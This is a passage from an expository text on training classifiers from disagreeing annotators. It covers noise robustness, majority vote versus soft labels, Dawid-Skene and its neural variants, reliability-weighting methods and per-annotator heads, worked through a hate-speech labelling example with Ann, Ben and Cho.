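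An annotator's influence on a network's prediction depends on their share of the labels on similar items, which can differ from their share of the whole dataset. In the Arabic comments that Bazaid and Zubiaga collected, Saudi annotators supplied every label on the Saudi comments. A network that recognises the dialect can learn the Saudi annotators' standard for those comments, even though six of the nine annotators are not Saudi. Balancing the annotators' total numbers of labels would not change this.

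Shwartzman and colleagues trained networks on all 11 of annotator 1's lesion training scans and on 11, five or four of annotator 2's. With 11 from each, the networks' outlines had an overlap of 0.80 with annotator 1's and 0.79 with annotator 2's. With 11 and four, the overlaps were 0.78 and 0.77. Annotator 1 supplied 73% of the outlines in the second case, so networks that learned the weighted average should have been clearly closer to annotator 1, but the gap stayed at 0.01. However, the differences are much smaller than the spread between scans, and 11 scans are probably too few for the conditions of the derivation to hold.

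### Why random errors cancel and systematic ones do not

*Who Said What* includes an experiment on how many wrong labels a network can tolerate. The researchers took 50,000 images from a standard collection of handwritten digits and replaced some of the correct labels with wrong ones, each chosen at random from the other nine digits. They then trained a small network on the images, and the wrong labels stayed the same throughout training.

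| Share of training labels that are wrong | Errors on the test images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

The weighted average explains how the network can be much more accurate than its labels. When 80% of the labels are wrong, an image of a 7 still has a 20% chance of being labelled 7, while each of the nine wrong digits has only an 8.9% chance. Across thousands of similar images, 7 remains the most common label, so the network predicts it. By this reasoning, the correct digit stays the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. With a finite number of images, its lead becomes hard to detect before that point, and the researchers found that errors rose steeply once the labels were extremely unreliable.

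The result depends on the errors being random. If every wrong label were instead the next digit up, so that a mislabelled 7 always became an 8, the correct digit would no longer be the most common label once more than half the labels were wrong. A network trained on labels that were 60% wrong in this way would be wrong almost every time, whereas the one trained on labels that were 80% wrong at random was right on 92% of the images. A network will also learn a rare error if the error follows a recognisable pattern, as when an annotator labels 99% of digits correctly but reads every 7 with a crossbar as a 4.

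The same contrast applies to Cho, who supplies a third of the labels. If Cho had clicked the wrong button on 120 random posts, 12% of Cho's labels on every kind of post would be wrong. Each predicted probability would move by about four percentage points, and no post would change class. Cho's 120 dissents are instead concentrated on the sarcastic posts, so they move the predicted probability there by 33 points.

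Majority vote also removes random errors. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, give the formula for annotators who make independent errors. If each of three annotators is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

e³ + 3e²(1 − e)

For e = 0.2, the majority's error rate is 0.104, about half that of a single annotator. For e = 0.4, it is 0.352, which is hardly an improvement. The formula does not apply when annotators make the same mistakes on the same items. If all three misread the same sarcastic comments, the majority label is wrong for those comments too.

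This probably also explains why the lesion networks differed more consistently than the people who trained them. When an annotator draws an outline slightly too wide on one scan and slightly too narrow on the next, the network averages out the variation. But it keeps an annotator's tendency to draw small outlines on every scan, and with less random variation to obscure it, that tendency shows up in nearly every comparison.

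Better algorithms cannot fully solve the problem of systematic errors. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that when the chance of a wrong label depends on the item, even the best method's worst-case error has a lower bound proportional to the amount of noise. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, comes close to the best possible worst-case performance. Both results assume that a correct label exists. The labels would be the same whether Cho is right about the sarcastic posts or Ann and Ben are, so a method needs further assumptions or evidence to tell who is right.

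### Majority vote, soft labels and separate labels

A developer who wants to keep every label can train on soft labels or present each label as a separate example. For a sarcastic post with labels 0, 0 and 1, the slopes of the three separate losses with respect to the sum z from the first section are p, p and p − 1. They add up to 3(p − 1/3), three times the slope for a soft label of 1/3. If every post has the same number of labels, this factor is the same for every post, so both methods have the same minimum.

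Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested a variant that draws one of each image's labels at random at the start of every epoch. They prove that its expected loss equals the soft-label loss, although individual steps vary more, especially on items that annotators disagree on a lot. They used 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10H, each with about 50 labels. They measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the annotators' distribution using cross-entropy, where lower is better. Training on the majority vote scored 0.728, on soft labels 0.510 and on randomly drawn labels 0.505. Accuracy differed much less, at 85.7% for majority vote and about 87% for the other two.

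When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each image the label distribution of a different image, accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing. The benefit therefore came from matching each image with its own annotators' labels, not from softer targets in general. When they simulated having only 5 to 50 labels per image, drawn labels beat soft labels in every comparison, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Drawing a new label only every 50 epochs worsened the score from 0.503 to 0.669, presumably because the network had time to fit each label before the next one replaced it.

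Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison in *Learning from Disagreement*, training networks on six datasets. The table gives accuracy against reference labels and cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution.

| Task | Accuracy: majority vote | Accuracy: separate labels | Accuracy: soft labels | Cross-entropy: majority vote | Cross-entropy: separate labels | Cross-entropy: soft labels |
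|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 78.1% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 2.58 | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| New or already mentioned in a text | 90.7% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Medical relations | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Whether one text implies another | 60.7% | 60.0% | 60.9% | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Photographs of places (LabelMe) | 80.2% | 83.5% | 84.7% | 3.07 | 2.57 | 1.64 |
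| Small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 65.3% | 68.5% | 66.5% | 2.63 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

Majority vote has the worst cross-entropy on all six tasks, but its accuracy is often within a point or two of the other methods'. The comparison slightly favours soft labels, because Uma and colleagues tried several ways of turning votes into probabilities and reported the best one for each dataset.

The ranking of methods can reverse depending on the measure of success. On parts of speech, a network trained on experts' reference labels reached 89.1% accuracy against expert labels, well above any method in the table, but its cross-entropy against the crowd's labels was 3.35, worse than all of them. Uma and colleagues left out subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language, so their results mostly concern disagreement caused by ambiguity, difficulty and error.

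Soft labels seem to help more when the items are more ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) measures the gain from correcting labels by majority vote, then the additional gain from using soft labels. Soft labels added a further 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on a set of ambiguous digits, more than on ordinary digits. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large comparison from 2025 in which soft labels and separate labels both led to predictions that matched the spread of human answers better than those of more complex methods.

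Training on majority votes makes a network overconfident about contested items, as *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) also argues. Suppose each annotator independently calls posts of some kind hateful with probability 0.6. A network trained on soft labels learns to predict 0.6. But the majority of three annotators says "hateful" 65% of the time, and the majority of nine says it 73% of the time. A network trained on majority votes therefore becomes more confident as the developer hires more annotators, even though each annotator is no more certain than before.

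The two methods can also result in different classifications of the same posts. Imagine a group of posts that a network cannot tell apart. On 60% of them, two of the three annotators say "hateful", and on the other 40% nobody does. Majority vote labels 60% of the posts hateful, so a network trained on those labels classes them all as hateful. But only 40% of the individual labels are "hateful", so a network trained on soft labels classes them all as "not hateful".

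Majority vote is sometimes better than training on all the labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a model in which annotators label items independently and are less consistent near the boundary between the classes. If the classifier's formula describes this process correctly, training on all the labels gives accurate probabilities and makes better use of additional annotators. If the formula is wrong, for example because it ignores differences in reliability, additional annotators may stop improving a classifier trained on all the labels, while majority vote continues to improve slowly. Wei and colleagues find that training on all the labels is preferable when errors are frequent or annotators are few, and that majority vote is preferable otherwise. Their theory compares only upper limits on the error, but they also report supporting experiments.

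Both analyses treat disagreement as noise around a shared answer. Cheng and colleagues assume that all annotators draw the boundary between the classes in the same place, and Wei and colleagues assume that errors depend only on an item's true class. Cho's labels on the sarcastic posts violate both assumptions, so a developer cannot use either analysis to decide how to combine them with Ann's and Ben's.

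## Methods that estimate how reliable each annotator is

When Ann and Ben call a sarcastic post harmless and Cho calls it hateful, the labels alone do not show who is right. Many training methods assume that every item has one correct but unobserved class, called the latent truth, and that each annotator reports it with some rate of error. An algorithm then estimates the correct classes and the error rates together, and gives more weight to annotators who seem to make fewer errors.

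### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard version in 1979. They described each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each true class. One annotator's matrix might look like this:

| True class | Share labelled "hateful" | Share labelled "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Not hateful | 0.30 | 0.70 |

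This annotator misses few hateful posts but also flags many harmless ones. The model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for all items in a class, and that annotators make errors independently.

Nobody knows the true classes or the matrices at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Give each item provisional class probabilities, usually the shares of annotators who chose each class.
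2. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by counting labels. A post with a probability of 2/3 of being hateful adds 2/3 of a count to the "hateful" row and 1/3 to the other row. Estimate how common each class is in the same way.
3. Use the new matrices to recompute the class probabilities of each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities. EM can converge to a solution that is not the best one, so the result can depend on the starting point.

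Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, give the formula for step 3:

P(class k | labels) ∝ P(k) × Π π_a(k, y_a)

P(k) is how common class k is, and π_a(k, y_a) is the probability that annotator a gives the label y_a to an item of class k. The product runs over the annotators who labelled the item.

Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and half of all posts are hateful. The most accurate annotator calls a post hateful, and the other two disagree. The probability of getting these three labels is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 if the post is hateful and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 if it is not. The probability that the post is hateful is therefore 0.072/(0.072 + 0.048) = 0.6, even though two of the three annotators said it was not.

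Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote. An annotator with accuracy q adds ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of being right, to the total for the class they chose. Here the three votes have weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so the first outweighs the other two, which add up to 1.79. The weight is zero for an annotator who is right half the time and negative for one who is usually wrong, whose vote therefore counts against the class they chose. The result also depends on how common each class is. If only 30% of posts were hateful, the same three labels would give a probability of 0.39 that the post is hateful, and the majority would win.

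With a full confusion matrix, an annotator's two labels can carry different weights. For the annotator in the table above, a "hateful" label adds ln(0.95/0.30) = 1.15 to the evidence for "hateful", while a "not hateful" label adds ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64 to the evidence for "not hateful". The second weight is larger because this annotator flags posts freely and so rarely passes a hateful one.

### The estimates for Ann, Ben and Cho

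A simplified version of the algorithm gives each annotator a single accuracy for both classes and treats the classes as equally common. For the 1,000 posts that Ann, Ben and Cho labelled, the best-fitting accuracies are 97.2%, 94.5% and 87.1%. These are very close to the rates at which each matches the majority vote, which are 97%, 95% and 88%.

| Kind of post | Who dissents | Dissenter's share of the soft label | Estimated probability that the dissenter is right |
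|---|---|---|---|
| Insults aimed at politicians | Ann | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Posts that quote a slur | Ben | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Sarcastic remarks about a group | Cho | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The majority label is still the most probable class on every post, but a network trained on these probabilities would learn almost nothing from Cho's dissenting labels. Training on soft labels would instead raise its prediction for the sarcastic posts to 1/3. If a platform sends every post with a probability above 0.3 to a moderator, the sarcastic posts would be reviewed with the network trained on soft labels but not with the one trained on these probabilities.

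### Confusion matrices inside a network

The original algorithm uses only the labels, not the text of the posts. In 2010 Vikas Raykar and colleagues combined it with a logistic regression classifier and estimated the classifier and the annotators' reliability together. The classifier's prediction for each item replaces P(k), the general frequency of the class. The algorithm retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities, re-estimates each annotator's reliability and repeats. In the example with three annotators, the labels alone give odds of 1.5 to 1 for "hateful". If the classifier gives the post only a 0.2 probability of being hateful based on its text, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.375, a probability of 0.27.

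Retraining a large network in every round is slow. Filipe Rodrigues and Francisco Pereira avoided this in 2018 with the crowd layer, which lets gradient descent adjust the network and the annotators' matrices at the same time. The network outputs p(x), its class probabilities for item x. A separate matrix W_a for each annotator then converts p(x) into a prediction of that annotator's label. The loss adds up the cross-entropy (CE) over all the labels that annotators gave:

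L = Σ_i Σ_a CE(softmax(W_a p(x_i)), y_ia)

The softmax function generalises the sigmoid to several classes by turning any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If an annotator often confuses two classes, training can adjust that annotator's matrix without changing p(x). After training, the developer discards the matrices and uses p(x) as the classifier. Models with annotator heads also predict each annotator's labels, but those predictions are the aim of such models.

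The entries of W_a can be any numbers, so W_a only resembles a confusion matrix. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, use a matrix of actual probabilities, A_a, and add a penalty:

L = Σ_i Σ_a CE(A_a p(x_i), y_ia) + λ Σ_a tr(A_a)

The trace, tr(A_a), is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which are the annotator's estimated accuracies on each class. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this loss makes the estimated accuracies as low as they can be while still fitting the labels.

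### Why the matrices need a constraint

A constraint is needed because the labels alone do not determine the matrices. Suppose an annotator gives the correct label to 80% of the posts in each of two classes. Each row of the following table gives a different explanation of those labels.

| Network's probability for the correct class | Annotator's estimated accuracy | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
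| 0.9 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the network and the matrix together predict that the annotator will give the correct label 80% of the time. All four rows therefore have the same cross-entropy, as do infinitely many combinations between them. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. Ordinary training learns the third row, since it treats the annotator as perfect and reproduces the average label. The trace penalty favours the first row over the second and third because the first attributes all the inconsistency to the annotator.

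The fourth row has the lowest trace, but its network is always wrong and its annotator is wrong 80% of the time. The penalty cannot exclude this reversed solution, so Tanno and colleagues make it hard to reach by starting every matrix at perfect accuracy. They also prove that the smallest trace identifies the true matrices if the model fits the labels exactly and both the true and the estimated average matrices are "diagonally dominant". A matrix averaged over annotators is diagonally dominant if each label is more likely for items of its own class than for items of any other class.

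To test the method, the researchers simulated four annotators for a collection of small photographs. The first sometimes guessed, the second mixed up similar categories such as cats and dogs, the third confused neighbouring categories, and the fourth had learned the wrong names for the categories. On average, only 45% of their labels were correct. The table gives the trained networks' accuracy.

| Method | All four label every image | One label per image |
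|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, majority vote if there are several labels | 52.3% | 36.0% |
| EM, following Raykar and colleagues | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| Confusion matrices without the penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| Confusion matrices with the penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving each annotator a matrix and training the matrices together with the network. The penalty added about one percentage point of accuracy and halved the error in the estimated matrices when all four annotators labelled every image. The simulated annotators fit the model's assumptions because their errors depended only on an image's class. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy dropped steeply for every method once the average matrix was no longer diagonally dominant.

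Tanno and colleagues also trained a network on 240,000 heart ultrasound images that six sonographers and two non-experts had labelled. The estimated accuracies separated the non-experts from the sonographers. The reference labels came from three more experienced sonographers, and the researchers kept only images on which all three agreed. This excluded the images most open to dispute, where reliability estimates would be hardest to check.

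### Shared mistakes and groups that label alike

Annotators often make the same mistakes, which contradicts the assumption that their errors are independent. Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, found that 61.0% of the annotators of a photograph collection had labelled streets as "inside city", and 63.6% of the annotators of a set of music clips had labelled metal as rock. If most annotators make the same mistake, a method that assumes independent errors can treat the wrong label as correct.

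Their method, CoNAL, adds one confusion matrix that all annotators share to the individual ones. The predicted label is a mixture of the two:

P(label) = ω × P(label | shared matrix) + (1 − ω) × P(label | individual matrix)

A small network computes ω for each pair of annotator and item, so the method can attribute a person's label on a blurry photograph to the common confusion and their label on a clear one to their own habits. An extra loss term keeps the two kinds of matrix from becoming identical.

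| Method | Photographs | Music clips |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 72.5% |
| Tanno and colleagues' penalty | 82.8% | 79.1% |
| Crowd layer | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| CoNAL | 87.1% | 84.1% |

CoNAL reached 67.2% on photographs of open country, which annotators often mistook for forest, compared with 54.2% for the best alternative. It had no clear advantage in simulations without shared confusions. The trace penalty in Tanno and colleagues' loss pushes confusion matrices away from perfect accuracy, not towards it as Chu and colleagues describe.

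Shared labelling habits can also make a group of annotators look too reliable. Suppose Amy again gives every post the same label as Ann. If their errors were independent, even rare errors would sometimes make them disagree. They never disagree in 1,000 posts, so the simplified Dawid-Skene model fits best with both annotators' accuracy set to 100%. Ann's label then becomes the estimated truth on every post, including the 30 insults aimed at politicians, where Ben and Cho both disagree with her. Majority vote would at least have produced ties on those posts.

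*Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (Herde, Huseljic and Sick, 2023) addresses this with a method called MaDL. It learns an embedding for each annotator, a list of numbers that places annotators with similar labelling patterns close together. It then weights each annotator's part of the loss in inverse proportion to how crowded their neighbourhood is, with the weights adding up to the number of annotators. Suppose Ann and Amy sit at the same point, while Ben and Cho are far from them and from each other. Ann and Amy each get a weight of 2/3 and Ben and Cho each get 4/3, so Ann and Amy together count as much as Ben.

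Herde and colleagues prove that if annotators fall into groups with identical labels, and the estimated crowding around each annotator matches the size of their group, the weighted loss is proportional to the loss computed with one annotator from each group. Hiring more people who label exactly as Ann does would then not give her view more weight. In practice, annotators in a group don't label identically, so MaDL estimates their similarity from the distances between their embeddings.

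However, annotators can give similar labels without sharing a bias. Two careful annotators who work independently will agree on most items because both are usually right. Their embeddings may lie close together, and MaDL could then give them the combined weight of one person. Ann and Ben agree on 92% of posts, which could be because they share a bias or because both are usually right. If MaDL placed them at the same point, their combined weight would equal Cho's.

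### Simpler weights and harder items

A full confusion matrix is difficult to estimate for someone who labelled only a few items. CROWDLAB, the method that Goh and colleagues propose, uses one weight per annotator and needs no repeated rounds of estimation:

w_a = 1 − (1 − s_a)/(1 − A)

Here s_a is how often annotator a agrees with others who labelled the same items, and A is how often always choosing the most common class would match the majority vote. An annotator whose s_a is no higher than A gets a weight of zero or less.

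Ann agrees with the other two in 88.5% of comparisons, Ben in 87.5% and Cho in 84%. If the majority labels 70% of the posts "not hateful", CROWDLAB gives them weights of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.47. It then softens each label to allow for a typical rate of error, and takes a weighted average of the annotators' labels and the predictions of an already trained classifier. Without the classifier, it gives the sarcastic posts a probability of 0.31 of being hateful. Dawid-Skene gives 0.01 because it assumes the annotators are independent and multiplies their evidence, whereas CROWDLAB averages it. Both methods rank Cho last, but they discount Cho's labels to very different degrees.

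Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on 10,000 photographs labelled by 511 annotators, selected from the least accurate upward. They used CROWDLAB and other methods to rank the majority labels from most to least doubtful. With the weaker of two classifiers, errors were 11.8 times as common among CROWDLAB's 500 most doubtful labels as in a random sample. The figure was 8.5 for Dawid-Skene, 4.7 for simple agreement and 10.2 for the classifier's confidence alone. Much of CROWDLAB's advantage over Dawid-Skene therefore probably came from using the images.

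Some items are harder than others, and a wrong answer to a hard item says less about the person who gave it. Item response theory, which educational researchers developed to analyse tests, takes this into account. Test questions normally come with known answers. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, adapted the theory to labels without them. In the simplest version, annotator a has an ability θ_a, item i has a difficulty d_i, and the annotator is right with probability

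P(correct) = sigmoid(θ_a − d_i)

With two classes, the log-odds of this probability are θ_a − d_i, which is the weight of the annotator's vote. Suppose the three annotators from before have their accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on an item of difficulty 0. The most accurate annotator's vote then has a weight of 2.20 and outweighs the other two, which total 1.79. On an easier item, with a difficulty of −1, each vote's weight rises by 1, so the other two outweigh the most accurate annotator by 3.79 to 3.20. The number of votes matters more on easy items because even a weak annotator is usually right about them.

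The algorithm starts from the majority vote, then alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties. Richer versions add other properties of the items, or a confusion matrix for each annotator. Wullschleger and colleagues compared the inferred labels with expert answers on six datasets. The table gives F1 scores for one of the versions with confusion matrices. These scores use the token-F1 formula, applied to classes.

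| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Item response with confusion matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike animals | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Music genres | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether one text implies another | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Photographs, about 51 labels each | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Photographs, 3 labels each | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Both methods usually improve on majority vote, but they differ little from each other. With about 51 labels per image, majority vote makes almost no errors for them to correct.

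Better labels did not always produce better networks. The researchers trained classifiers with majority vote and eleven other methods, and none of the eleven significantly improved on majority vote in both F1 and calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies). On the animal pictures, the crowd layer scored 0.71, compared with 0.80 for majority vote, 0.83 for the best item response method and 0.91 for training on the true labels. On the task of judging whether one text implies another, training on the true labels scored 0.68, the same as majority vote, so label errors were not what limited the networks' performance. The researchers did not tune each method's settings, and tuning can change such rankings.

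### Learning reliability while fine-tuning a language model

Developers often adapt a language model to a classification task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate the annotators' reliability during this step. Their model treats each label as a mixture of the network's own prediction and a blind guess among K classes:

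P(y) = β_a p(y) + (1 − β_a)/K

β_a lies between 0 and 1 and represents the annotator's expertise. Training adjusts the network and the β values together to minimise −log P(y) over all labels. If every β_a is 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

Differentiating the loss shows how REALM discounts a label. Compared with ordinary training, it multiplies the label's pull on the network by

β_a p(y) / (β_a p(y) + (1 − β_a)/K)

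This is the estimated probability that the label was not a guess. With two classes and an annotator with β_a = 0.8, a label keeps 88% of its usual influence on the network if the network already assigns it a probability of 0.9, but only 29% if the network assigns it 0.05. Labels to which the network assigns a low probability count least, even when they come from an annotator with a fairly high β_a.

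Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model Flan-T5 on four datasets with real annotators. The table gives the accuracy of the version with 250 million parameters. Majority vote and Dawid-Skene need several labels per item, so their results appear only on the right side of the table.

| Dataset | One label per item: ordinary | One label per item: REALM | All labels: ordinary | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid-Skene | All labels: REALM |
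|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

The selection of annotators favoured REALM. For each dataset, the researchers picked the people who agreed most and least with the reference labels and left out the rest. The trained annotators of the Reddit comments were of similar quality, and REALM made almost no difference on that dataset. On the two Wikipedia tasks, what counts as an attack or as toxic is partly a matter of judgement, so "reliable" means close to the standard used for the reference labels.

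Further experiments used simulated annotators on multiple-choice questions, where the correct answers are known. REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, by an average of five points. In the hardest settings, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. In one such setting, all three annotators answered every question in a set of four-option science questions. The network trained on Dawid-Skene's labels scored 19.4%, ordinary fine-tuning scored 44.9%, and REALM scored 56.6%. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the unreliable majority pulled Dawid-Skene's estimates towards the wrong consensus.

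REALM's success in this setting is surprising, especially on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. Ghiasvand and colleagues call the weak annotators "near-random", but random guessing would be right half the time, and these annotators are right only 10% of the time. The two weak annotators agree with each other on 82% of questions, and each agrees with the accurate annotator on only 18%. Nothing in the labels shows that the pair is wrong, yet REALM scored 64.8%, against 35.1% for Dawid-Skene. Flan-T5's earlier training probably helped by giving it some idea of the answers before it saw any labels. That advantage was not enough with nine weak annotators, one accurate one and a single label per question, where REALM's accuracy on PIQA fell to 43.6%, which is below chance.

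A language model's prior tendencies could also decide disputes that have no answer key. If the model already tended to classify sarcastic remarks as harmless, it would give Cho's labels a low probability, and REALM would lower Cho's β. If it tended to classify them as harmful, the same labels would give Cho a higher β.

A learned β also differs from the annotator's accuracy, because an annotator who guesses among K options is still right 1/K of the time. With four options, β = 0.33 corresponds to an accuracy of about 50% if the network's predictions are correct. For annotators with a true accuracy of 90%, the estimates of β ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 on the tasks with more than two options. In the hardest setting on PIQA, REALM ranked the annotators correctly, but the accurate annotator's β was only 0.28, which greatly understated how good that annotator was.

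### When agreement looks like skill

All these methods judge annotators mainly by comparing them with other annotators, or with a network that learned from those annotators. This often works when the questions have definite answers. Wullschleger and colleagues estimated annotators' abilities with and without expert answers, and the two sets of estimates were closely correlated on five of their six datasets. Most annotators were right more often than not, so someone who often disagreed with the rest was usually making mistakes.

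The comparison fails when the majority shares an error. Suppose the platform's policy does prohibit sarcastic attacks on groups, and the majority is right about everything else. In that case, Cho labelled all 1,000 posts correctly, while Ann made 150 mistakes and Ben made 170, each including the same 120 on the sarcastic posts. Because the labels have not changed, Dawid-Skene still estimates their accuracies at 97% for Ann, 94% for Ben and 87% for Cho, which ranks Cho last.

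A developer cannot detect this problem from the model's fit. With its estimated accuracies, the simplified model exactly reproduces the observed pattern: 800 unanimous posts, 120 on which Cho dissents, 50 on which Ben does and 30 on which Ann does. If Ann's and Ben's errors, at rates of 15% and 17%, were independent, they would coincide on only about 26 posts, not 120, but a developer would need the correct labels to see this discrepancy. More annotators could reveal that errors are not independent, but that alone would not show which side is making them.

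More flexible confusion matrices do not solve this problem. MaDL can let an annotator's matrix depend on the item, so it could learn that Cho labels sarcastic posts hateful but not other posts. It would still treat this habit as an error if it estimated that the sarcastic posts were harmless. CoNAL's shared matrix can represent a mistake that most annotators make, but the labels do not show whether Ann and Ben share a confusion or Cho alone is confused. Settling this requires an independent source, such as a policy expert who reviews a sample of the sarcastic posts.

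If annotators disagree because their standards differ, none of them has necessarily made a mistake. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their estimates of annotators' ability could be biased against people with valid minority views. A developer who removes annotators with low estimates, or pays them less, would then also remove those views from the data.

*NUTMEG* (2025) addresses this problem by allowing different groups of annotators to have different correct labels for the same item. Its statistical model uses information about the annotators' backgrounds to divide them into groups. It also estimates how competent each annotator is, so it can separate a group's consistent view from careless labelling.

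Suppose 20 annotators share Ann's view of sarcasm, 10 share Cho's, and the two sides belong to different groups recorded in the data. Dawid-Skene would treat the 10 as less reliable. A model that estimates a separate true label for each group can treat the sarcastic posts as harmless for the larger group and hateful for the smaller one. It could still discount the labels of someone in the smaller group who clicks at random, because that person would disagree with the other nine.

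The approach depends on having the right groups. If Cho is the only member of a group, there is nobody to compare Cho with, so a personal standard looks the same as repeated errors. If the recorded groups follow age but opinions about sarcasm follow political views, Cho will be in the minority within a group and may again look careless. If a whole group shares an error, it will look like that group's truth. Where the groups' truths differ, a developer who needs one label per post still has to choose between them.

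## Methods that predict each annotator separately

A developer can also leave the dispute between Ann, Ben and Cho unresolved during training. The network learns to predict the label each person would give a sarcastic post, such as "not hateful" for Ann and Ben and "hateful" for Cho, instead of estimating the post's true class. These predictions don't conflict, because each is about a different person. If the platform needs a single decision, the developer must choose a rule for combining the predictions, and that rule determines whose judgement prevails.

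### The case for keeping annotators apart

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) argue that many disagreements about hate speech and emotion come from people's values and experience. They cite a finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically label hate speech differently from crowdworkers. Majority vote discards such a group's view wherever the group is outnumbered.

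They also point out that majority labels can contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose 20 annotators share Ann's view of sarcasm and 10 share Cho's, and three of them, chosen at random, label each post. About a quarter of the sarcastic posts will go to at least two annotators who share Cho's view and be labelled "hateful", while the rest will not. Nothing in the text explains the difference, so a network trained on the majority labels has to treat it as noise. A network that is also given the identities of each post's annotators can predict every label.

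*Who Said What* adds a technical argument that applies even when a correct answer exists. A list of each doctor's opinion of an image contains more information than the average of those opinions, so each training image constrains the network more. This should help with new images as long as the extra outputs don't add too many parameters.

### One output for each doctor

The researchers tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and trainees had graded the 126,522 training images, though most had graded only a small fraction of them. The network had shared layers and 31 separate outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for everyone else combined. The loss for each image was the sum of the cross-entropies for only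 the doctors who had graded it.

In a second phase, the researchers froze the network and learned one averaging weight per doctor. The loss for an image was

L = CE(Σ w_j p_j / Σ w_j, average grade)

The average grade comes from the doctors who graded the image, and both sums run over the doctors who did not. If two doctors graded an image, the weighted predictions of the other 29 outputs had to match those two doctors' grades. A doctor's weight therefore depends on how much their predicted opinion helps to predict their colleagues' opinions. Doctors whose errors differ from everyone else's tend to get more weight than equally accurate doctors who make the common errors, because their predictions improve the weighted average more.

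Three retina specialists graded the 3,547 test images and discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

| Method | Errors on the test images |
|---|---|
| One output, trained on the doctors' average | 23.83% |
| One output, trained on labels from an EM algorithm | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, plain average | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |

Most of the improvement came from predicting the doctors separately. Letting the weights vary from image to image brought no further improvement (20.63%). The learned weights suit a task where a committee can settle the answer. On hate speech, the same procedure would probably give Cho a low weight, because Cho's predicted labels for sarcastic posts do not help predict Ann's or Ben's.

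### Annotator heads

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues applied a similar design to text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a post x into a list of 768 numbers, h(x). Each annotator has a head, a small output layer with its own weights V_a, which converts h(x) into a prediction of that person's label:

L = Σ_i Σ_a CE(softmax(V_a h(x_i)), y_ia)

The second sum covers only the annotators who labelled item i. Every label adjusts the shared layers, but Cho's labels alone adjust Cho's head.

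A head receives the full description h(x), whereas the crowd layer receives only the class probabilities and must treat two posts with the same probabilities identically. A head can therefore learn that Cho calls sarcastic posts hateful and other mild posts harmless, even if a network with a single output would give both kinds the same probability of being harmless.

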